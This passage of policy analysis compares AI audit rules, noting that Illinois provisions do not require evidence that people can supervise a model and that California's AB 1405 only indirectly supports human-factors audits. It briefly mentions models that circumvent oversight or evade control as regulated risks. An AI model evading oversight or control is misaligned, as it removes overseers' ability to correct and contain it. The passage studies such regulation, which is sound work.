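| Publication | Statement of scope, result and limitations | Summary and redacted report | Report goes to the audited company |
| Checks on assessors | Routine and random reviews | None in the audit provisions | State may investigate after a complaint |
| Evidence on human users | Depends on the use assessed | Not required | Not required |

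The Illinois audit provisions don't require a user test, a count of use errors or any other evidence that people can supervise a model. The developer must publish the model's intended uses and explain how it manages the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight, but it could do both without observing any users.

The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most of the failures that human-factors assessments are meant to find. It covers harm above a high threshold from a model that helps to create certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. If an AI adviser gave a reactor crew plausible but wrong advice and the crew followed it, any resulting accident would probably fall outside all three categories, even if the harm exceeded the threshold.

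AB 1405 could indirectly improve human-factors audits, because auditors must have any specialised expertise the subject requires and must report what they did not assess. But the law covers audits of compliance with other state laws, so an auditor would have to examine how people use an AI system only if one of those laws made it necessary.
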